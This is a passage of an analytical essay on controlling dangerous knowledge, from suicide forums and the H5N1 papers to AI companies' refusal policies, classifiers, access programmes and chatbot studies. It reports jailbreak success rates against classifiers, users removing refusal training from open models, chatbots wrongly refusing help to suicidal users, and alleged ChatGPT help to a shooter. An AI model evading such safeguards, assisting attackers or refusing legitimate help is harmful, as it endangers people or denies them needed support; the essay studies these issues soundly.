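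The forum blocked visitors with British internet addresses in July 2025. In November the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide helpline, found that these visitors could still reach a copy of the site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025). Ofcom fined the operator £950,000 in May 2026 and prepared to ask a court to make internet providers block the site. The operator then closed a remaining gap in the block that had let in registered British users. On July 20 Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal options left, because a court can order a block only while a site is still breaking the rules. The operator had not paid the fine.

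The forum's block prevents the vast majority of people in Britain from opening the site, though Ofcom accepts that it does not stop everyone. The big search engines have also removed links to the forum. If small obstacles save lives, these measures are worth having. But the operator could lift the block at any time, and Ofcom cannot get an order in advance that would take effect if this happened. The Samaritans also warned that such material often moves elsewhere online, LBC reported.

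Fines look like the least useful part of the system against operators abroad. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid two of the 11 fines issued under the Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). She accepted that Ofcom might never recover the money if foreign courts got in the way. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), an American lawyer who is suing Ofcom, called this an admission of defeat. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026), a British internet lawyer, wrote that three years after the Act became law, "no-one is happy". Bereaved families think Ofcom has been too slow, while other critics think the Act makes websites remove too much lawful speech.

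### Reporting guidelines and helpline notices

Editors have developed rules for covering suicide, because journalists cannot refuse to cover it and few people would want them to. In guidelines first published in 2000, the World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method or location in detail, not to sensationalise a death or present it as a solution to problems, and to tell readers where to get help. The warning against sensationalism addresses what Bostrom called an evocation hazard, the harm that comes from vivid presentation.

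The best-known evidence comes from Vienna. Suicides on the city's underground railway had been rising, and newspapers had been covering them dramatically. In 1987 an Austrian suicide prevention association persuaded editors to tone down the coverage, and suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80 percent between the first and second halves of the year. The numbers were small, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. But suicides and attempts stayed low for years, and Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck later estimated that the guidelines had prevented about 81 suicides a year across Austria, with a wide margin of error.

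In a 2020 BMJ paper, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of media coverage and found that suicides rose by 13 percent in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 percent. Because the total also rose, people switching from one method to another cannot explain the whole increase. However, celebrity coverage may affect people because they identify with the dead person, as well as through the information it gives, so the figures do not apply directly to a manual.

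Since 2010 Google has displayed a helpline number above the results of some searches about suicide. Users still get the results, so Google does not need to judge why they are searching, and a novelist doing research loses nothing by seeing the number. The notice also reaches people as they search, which newspaper guidelines cannot do. AI companies have copied it in their chatbots.

Evidence that such notices save lives is weaker. The closest evidence concerns a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic, named after the number of the national suicide helpline, about a caller who decides to live. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that during the 34 days when the song got the most public attention, the helpline received about 9,900 more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected among people aged 10 to 19, a drop of 5.5 percent. But a hit song about recovery is much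 more persuasive than a box above a list of links. In 2019, Scherr, Haim and Arendt found that Google displayed its notice much less often in some countries and languages than in others, so many of the people searching never saw a number to call.

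## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked two scientific journals to remove the methods from papers about the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nearly everyone who caught it had been in close contact with infected poultry. But about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died. Two laboratories had now produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough substitute for humans. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had submitted his paper to the American journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had submitted his to the British journal Nature.

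The cases for secrecy and for publishing were each stronger in one way than they had been for the hydrogen bomb. A capable laboratory might be able to make a virus without an enormous industry behind it, but health officials who knew which mutations to look for might also spot a dangerous strain early.

### The request to the journals

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse, reviewed both manuscripts in October 2011. On November 30 it asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, according to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011). It wanted both journals to publish the general conclusions.

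The board's members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They still wanted the world to know that H5N1 could spread between mammals, because nobody had been sure of this before and governments could now prepare. In Bostrom's terms, they were willing to release the idea but not the data. Fouchier had already announced the basic result at a conference in Malta that September.

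Neither the board nor the Department of Health and Human Services, which relayed the board's advice, had legal power over the journals. The department had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a paper, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2003, while the government was considering rules of its own, many editors began voluntarily screening manuscripts for weapons potential and reserved the right to reject them. Like the NSA's review of cryptography papers, this screening had no legal force, and a rejected author could submit to a journal abroad.

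Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that some scientists accused the board of curtailing academic communication, while others thought it had done too little, too late. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

### A full text for readers with a need to know

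As a compromise, the government proposed that the journals print shortened papers and that officials set up a secure way to give the full versions to researchers who needed them. Both editors were open to this form of vetted access. Bruce Alberts, the editor of Science, said his response would depend heavily on a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Both journals prepared full and shortened versions.

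Someone then had to decide who could read the full papers. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment published in Nature, proposed giving the job to the World Health Organization (WHO), which already had a committee overseeing research on the smallpox virus. Experts would approve each reader, show the papers only on a screen and keep a record of who had seen them. *The Fight over Flu* also warned that national security officials would vet scientists by citizenship, which might exclude people from countries where H5N1 had killed patients and where doctors were most likely to see a pandemic begin.

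The scheme therefore had to give access to many readers in many countries, which made leaks more likely, and a single leak could put the text online permanently. As a made-up illustration, if 1,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the details, deliberately or by accident, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent.

It was also unclear which country's law would apply to the readers. American export rules exempt "fundamental research", but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A laboratory might then need a licence to discuss its own results with a foreign student in the same building. An American court could not easily punish a reader in another country who passed the paper on.

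Secrecy could also have damaged the flu monitoring that the research was supposed to improve. Under an agreement that WHO members had adopted in May 2011, countries shared flu samples and received some of the benefits from research on them. A country that could not read the results of that research might stop sending samples.

On February 16 and 17, 2012, the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to find a practical solution. They concluded there was no workable way to limit access and that, because the methods were not new, knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the editors had removed. They preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

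The group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Its enthusiasm for the benefits of the research is therefore unsurprising. Its practical objections to the compromise are more convincing, because the Department of Health and Human Services, which had backed the compromise, also came to think it infeasible. *One Study, Two Paths* quoted Ken Berns, a member of the advisory board, as saying that "no agency was willing to take it on".

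The scheme may have failed mainly for lack of time. The US government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service thought this system might serve as a model. But officials had only a few months to design an international version while two finished papers were on hold.

### The board reverses itself

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

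The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought the data could improve monitoring of wild strains, and feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States withheld the data.

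The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought Fouchier's virus did appear to be lethal and airborne, and that his paper could help someone misuse the research soon. They also doubted the paper's benefits. They thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread, and that watching for the mutations in the paper might distract scientists from more important ones. One dissenter complained to the NIH, the government's medical research agency, that the review had been flawed.

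The vote is weaker evidence that the papers were safe than it appears. Berns said the board reversed itself partly because it had learned it could not make the compromise work. In November the members could release the warning and hold back the method, but by March they effectively had to choose between publishing nearly everything and publishing nothing. Both the majority and the minority asked the government to develop a system of controlled access for future papers.

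Kawaoka made a version of the availability argument. In a *Nature* commentary, as summarised by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he said enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus of this kind, and that applications for access would create a "huge administrative burden". His first point is compatible with his claim that the new results mattered, because an attacker needs only one route to a dangerous virus, while health officials want to recognise as many as possible.

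Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The two journals drew different conclusions from the dispute. Nature had commissioned its own risk assessment, quoted in Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). The assessor thought that an exceptionally competent laboratory could use the paper as a starting point to develop a pandemic strain of the virus, but that the paper alone did not contain enough information to produce a fully dangerous one. Nature's editors decided never again to consider removing key details or limiting a paper to selected readers, so they would either publish a paper in full or reject it.

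Science continued to support an international system for readers with a need to know. Alberts said, "The supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me" (*US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy*, 2012). His reluctance makes sense, because the board had received a classified briefing before its second vote, and a journal editor normally has no access to classified information.

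### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government also decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to Science. The American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw export control as their only instrument, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European Union export rules cover technical information as well as equipment, though they exempt basic scientific research.

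Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. An official said Fouchier could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists did not need such licences. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains. As with the hydrogen bomb article and Bernstein's encryption code, the case ended without a binding answer to the main question. Export licensing was also poorly suited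 to controlling publication, because it lets officials approve one destination and refuse another, but a journal article reaches every country at once.

### From reviewing manuscripts to reviewing grants

The NIH had funded both studies but did not realise how sensitive the results were until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. On March 28, 2012, the day before the board met for its second review, the White House science office issued a policy to catch such work earlier. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven types of experiment. If a project raised concern, the agency could ask for changes to the experiment, agree in advance on how to publish the results, or end the funding.

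The NIH examined 785 projects under the new policy and found 10 that raised concern, seven of them on influenza. The Congressional Research Service warned that officials who review a long run of harmless projects may come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Reviewers also can't predict every dangerous result from a grant application. In 2001, researchers working on pest control unexpectedly made a discovery about mousepox that raised fears about smallpox.

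The government revised this system repeatedly, pausing funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014, resuming it in 2017 with an extra layer of review, and writing a broader policy in 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy.

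The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so an American agency would almost certainly have to refuse to fund the ferret experiments today. An independent body will review borderline proposals before agencies can fund them. Scientists who get a prohibited result unexpectedly must stop work and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

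The policy lists an "information hazard" among the harms that can justify a ban, so officials can exercise control at the discovery stage by refusing to fund an experiment because of what others might learn from it. Review at publication remains voluntary, and the policy only suggests that editors consider extra scrutiny for sensitive manuscripts. It doesn't ban privately funded research, and such a ban would require a new law.

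Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had suspended 40 projects under the 2025 order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects stay suspended until the agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body is in place.

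### Tiered access to biological data

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new pathogens, unless it involves certain foreign researchers or institutions. Some biosecurity specialists want to control the data that such work depends on because they worry that AI models trained on detailed pathogen data could help people design dangerous viruses. Their approach revives the idea of giving sensitive details only to approved readers.

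In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. Their framework has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. About 1 percent of biological data would face restrictions, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with co-author Jassi Pannu. More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing such data the way institutions govern sensitive health records, Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

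Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Developers of two families of biological AI models left information such as the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. This protection is weaker for known viruses, whose sequences are already public, than for data that nobody has collected yet. Yassif, of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wants controls on the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

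Several of the obstacles from 2012 look smaller now. Funders can attach conditions before a project starts, rather than when two papers are already finished. Leaks are easier to limit for software than for a text. If a tool stays on the developer's computers, an approved user can send it questions without getting a copy, and the developer can watch for misuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on how risky each tool is, with checks on who its users are. AI companies have also set up vetted-access programmes.

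A system like this could still be too slow in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem. In January 2020 scientists posted the new coronavirus's genome online for anyone to use, and vaccine developers began work within days. If officials restricted such a genome, they would need to approve legitimate users almost immediately, including people they had never dealt with.

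Vetting foreign scientists remains the hardest part. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposed a managed-access framework for American data, but a national system has little power over a user who leaks data abroad. American officials would probably also exclude some users by country. The 2026 policy already bars federal funding for life sciences research in China, where H5N1 first infected people in 1997.

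## How AI companies decide which requests to answer

A scientist who applies for restricted data may wait days for approval, but someone who asks an AI assistant a question expects an answer within seconds. The company therefore has to write its rules in advance and train the model to apply them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish their rules, but their models do not always follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules.

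### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a move away from a simple list of rules. For most risky requests, Claude is supposed to weigh how likely harm is, given the plausible reasons for asking, and how severe and reversible it would be. Claude should also consider how much its answer adds to what is freely available, and whether the answer gives step-by-step instructions or general information. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren considered severity at length but never estimated the probability of harm.

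Claude usually cannot check who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for the whole group. If thousands of people sent Hauptman's question about blowing up a house, most would be curious or writing fiction, and a general answer would satisfy them without helping a bomber much. Like a publisher, Claude is deciding what to tell a whole group of readers, though it words its answer for one person.

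The acceptable share of dangerous senders depends on how much harm the answer could do. Anthropic thinks some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer. Claude has to guess who the senders are, and for most questions nobody has good figures on how many of them mean harm. Details in the message can improve the guess. People who ask how to demolish a former wife's house are a much smaller and more worrying group than people who ask how demolition works.

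A stated profession or purpose can also change the answer. Claude may say more about maximum medicine doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor. But people sometimes lie about this, so the claim should count for more when a liar could do only limited harm.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is supposed to refuse a few kinds of request whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic calls these limits hard constraints, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives help with bioweapons as an example. Claude must also never help anyone create chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons capable of causing mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. The other constraints cover sexual images of children, extreme seizures of power, and threats to humanity or to human oversight of AI. Claude is supposed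 to follow them even when it can't rebut the user's argument.

The constraints on weapons closely resemble Volokh's exception for catastrophic harm. They apply only to flagrant cases, so a student's question about how vaccines work is weighed in the ordinary way. A vaccine researcher who asks a legitimate but very detailed question could still be refused.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people, with no exception for research or historical interest. If information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without instructions or calculations that would increase the danger. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, explained that the model may discuss any idea but should never give detailed instructions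 for building a bomb. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI restricts data hazards but tolerates most idea hazards.

How the model should respond also depends on what users say they plan to do. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a certain size. The model should apply the school formula and add a brief warning. In another, the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosive. The model should refuse, although the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the crime.

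Working out a volume for someone doesn't endorse their plan, so endorsement is an odd reason to refuse. A better reason is that few innocent people announce a plan to build a bomb, so refusing those who do will rarely turn away someone innocent, and the answer to their next question might help them build it. Refusing on this basis is close to applying the knowledge standard in section 842(p).

The Spec also forbids the model to ask about users' intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, much as Touré would not ask the teenagers why they wanted car bomb instructions. A dangerous user would probably lie anyway. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should assume the best and help. But the model then learns of a plan only from people careless or distressed enough to mention it, so the ban on detailed steps has to protect against those who hide their plans.

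OpenAI accepts the availability argument in some cases and rejects it in others. Its model may translate or summarise restricted text that a user supplies, because the user already has it. The model must not correct harmful instructions or fill gaps in them, which is sensible given that the FBI's examiners found some of the instructions in *The Anarchist Cookbook* dangerously incomplete. It must also refuse to give out private information about people, such as a politician's personal phone number, even if the information is online.

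On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the values is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

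The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec seems to have changed little about how the company handles requests for dangerous knowledge. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI kept its red lines, including never letting its models help create biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. It also kept the ranking of instructions, under which neither users nor software developers can override the most basic rules. Mowshowitz thought the contrast with Anthropic had widened, because OpenAI still writes rules for action while Anthropic emphasises character.

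Newly added guidance on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want could matter more over time. If a user described a plan last month, the model could in principle consider it when answering an innocent-looking question today. Libraries could not do this because they deliberately erased the records they would have needed.

### From judging the asker to limiting the answer

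Companies originally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI abandoned this approach. OpenAI researchers gave an earlier model, o3, two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Answering either request in full carried the same danger, because the danger came from the details in the answer.

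An alternative called safe completion focuses on what the answer contains. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. The test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to the idea of uplift. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a guide to stealing a car. If a user clearly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

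During training, one automated grader scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1, and another does the same for helpfulness. The model's reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model's reward is the answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the overview. But multiplication can also favor a less safe answer if it is more helpful. A more detailed answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the safe overview's. The method therefore depends heavily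 on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers.

To test safe completions, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had each model answer every prompt four times. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with this method, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so some of the improvement probably had other causes.

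The researchers therefore trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Safe completion again made answers to dual-use prompts safer. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably minor.

Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30 percent, with the rest tied.

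GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, automated graders marked some answers from both models as unsafe. Of these, 42.7 percent of o3's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's.

These results are good evidence that models can be more helpful without becoming less safe, but OpenAI ran the tests and wrote the policy that its automated graders applied. The human reviewers were a useful check, but the researchers had recruited them for general office skills. A reviewer without a biology degree could easily miss the one sentence in an answer that would help someone grow a pathogen.

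Researchers are trying similar methods with other models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals but steers it to explain them and offer constructive alternatives.

Under safe completion, all users get the general finding but not the method, even if they have a good reason to need it. The shortened bird flu papers would have treated readers in much the same way.

### Classifiers, bans and identity checks

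The model often can't detect misuse because it may have access to only one conversation. Companies therefore add further controls, starting with classifiers. These automated systems scan users' messages and the model's answers for dangerous content and can block either.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for classifiers aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early 2025 its researchers tested a version of Claude against 10,000 artificially generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary messages by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By January 2026 it had a version of the classifiers that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

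A block rate of 0.05% is very low, but the share of people trying to build weapons that could kill thousands is far lower. A service handling a billion messages a day would block 500,000 of them, and almost all would presumably come from harmless users. This is probably justified for weapons that deadly, since most blocked users lose one answer. It would be harder to justify for something like lock-picking.

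Companies can also ban accounts, but usually only after someone has misused the model. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts and alerted the victims, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded.

Classifiers and safe completions particularly frustrate security specialists and biologists, whose ordinary work can look like an attack. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets users who verify their identity do defensive security work that the automated checks might otherwise interrupt. It has a separate programme for approved life science institutions. Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations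 that could use it to fix them.

These are working versions of the need-to-know scheme that officials could not set up in time for the bird flu papers. A company can cut off an approved user at any time, which a journal can't do once it has sent someone a paper. However, an identity check doesn't show what someone will do. It also favours people with recognised employers, so an independent security researcher may find it harder to get access than an equally skilled bank employee.

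### When companies tell the police

OpenAI described its policy on reporting users in August 2025. When a user seems to be planning to hurt other people, automated systems send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month it announced an exception for users under 18 with suicidal thoughts. It would try to contact their parents and, if it could not reach them and the danger was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

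In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia, Canada, whose conversations its systems had flagged for violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet the threshold, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. OpenAI then found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban. It loosened its criteria for reporting and said that under the new ones it would have referred the first account to the police.

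OpenAI's reviewers in June had only disturbing conversations to judge by, and many people who write disturbing things never hurt anyone, so the case for calling the police looks clearer in hindsight than it did then. If a company reported every such conversation, most of the resulting police visits would be to people like Amy Simpson, the woman in Raleigh who had read a newspaper article about bombs. Still, a company has much more evidence than a librarian with a list of borrowed books, because users often explain their thoughts at length.

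Marie Bruce's handling of the threat to President Reagan suggests a compromise in which a company reports a threat at once but names the user only under a legal order. This could work when a threat isn't urgent, though the police can do little with a warning that doesn't include a name or a town.

### Thirty questions about suicide

The best-known independent test of how chatbots answer dangerous questions is a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, which produced 9,000 responses. Thirteen mental health clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be, on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

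The review article *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that three chatbots all declined to answer very-high-risk questions about suicide, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk ones. The chatbots were less reliable on questions between those two levels. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, the level just below very high, 78 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbots were also hesitant to answer questions from people seeking therapeutic help.

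The follow-up study *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this behaviour came from the model and how much from the product around it. In March 2026, the researchers put the same 30 questions to five chatbots, adding xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through the API, the connection developers use to build their own products, and collected 30,000 responses.

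| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers on public websites | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

The websites' extra safeguards evidently prevented many risky answers. A company that builds a homework helper or a video game on the API has no such safeguards unless it adds its own. Cantor and colleagues worry about a child who tells a game character about suicidal thoughts.

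ChatGPT seems to have become more cautious. On its website, it directly answered the high-risk questions about 41 percent of the time in 2026, just over half the 2025 rate. But the two studies used different models, and with only five high-risk questions, one question can change the figure a lot. Both studies also sent single messages, whereas people in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours.

The same data include a measure of wrongful refusals. The chatbots directly answered 72.4 percent of the questions in a group about therapeutic support on their websites and 91.2 percent through the API. But one of the five questions in that group was whether suicide might be justified, and clinicians had rated a direct answer to it as high-risk. Without that question, the chatbots answered about 86 percent of the time on their websites and almost always through the API.

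Grok accounts for most of the remaining gap. Two of the questions asked for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts, and Grok's website did not directly answer either of them in 200 attempts. Through the API, Grok answered all 200. xAI had presumably added a safeguard to protect suicidal people, but it kept advice from them. Some responses that the researchers counted as indirect still pointed to a crisis service, so these users may have received some help. Cantor and colleagues caution that refusing to engage with a suicidal person can also do harm.

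None of these questions came with a stated profession. Sun and colleagues studied the effect of context more directly in *CASE-Bench* (2025). They paired risky questions with descriptions of the situation in which someone asked them. Some situations made answering safe and others made it unsafe. More than 2,000 people then judged whether a chatbot should answer, and context strongly affected their judgments. In the safe situations, commercial models often refused questions that people thought they should answer. But the participants took each description as true, which a chatbot usually cannot verify.

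### Models that anyone can run

Almost all of these controls depend on the company running the model on its own computers. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the company can't ban their account, check their identity or review their conversations, and they can leave out the classifiers. The model's training to refuse remains at first, but users can change that too.

After adjusting for the mix of questions, Cantor and colleagues estimated that Llama answered directly 56.7 percent of the time on Meta's website and 76.9 percent through the API. The version they tested is open-weight, so someone running an unmodified private copy would probably get answers more like those from the API.

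Developers therefore have the most control before they release a model. OpenAI trained copies of its gpt-oss open-weight models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the models in August 2025. It found that the copies still fell short of its threshold for high risk and were only slightly more capable in biology than open models already available. This directly tested the availability argument, which most publishers of dangerous knowledge have only asserted. But each such release raises the level of what is already available, so the next developer can use the same argument to release a slightly more dangerous model.

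Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as some have done with biological models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text models by removing documents that could help with biological weapons. The models knew much less about the subject, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. Extensive further training on such material did not easily restore the knowledge. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so the method gives little protection against a user who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

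## AI companies sued over what their assistants told users

By June 2026, people had filed more than 20 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they blamed on ChatGPT, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Families of people who killed themselves filed some of the suits, and families of people shot by a ChatGPT user filed others. Most of the claims remain allegations. When a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, she assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would justify damages.

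### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty to murder. Waagmeester (2026), in *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*, described about 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, sent from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting. Morales's family had given the messages to the Florida Phoenix, a news site.

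Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence and defective design. She alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about weapons and when the student union was busy. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had already given a similar account. Joshi says ChatGPT should have refused to take part in these conversations and alerted a human that the police might need to investigate. She argues that the messages together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was about to hurt people.

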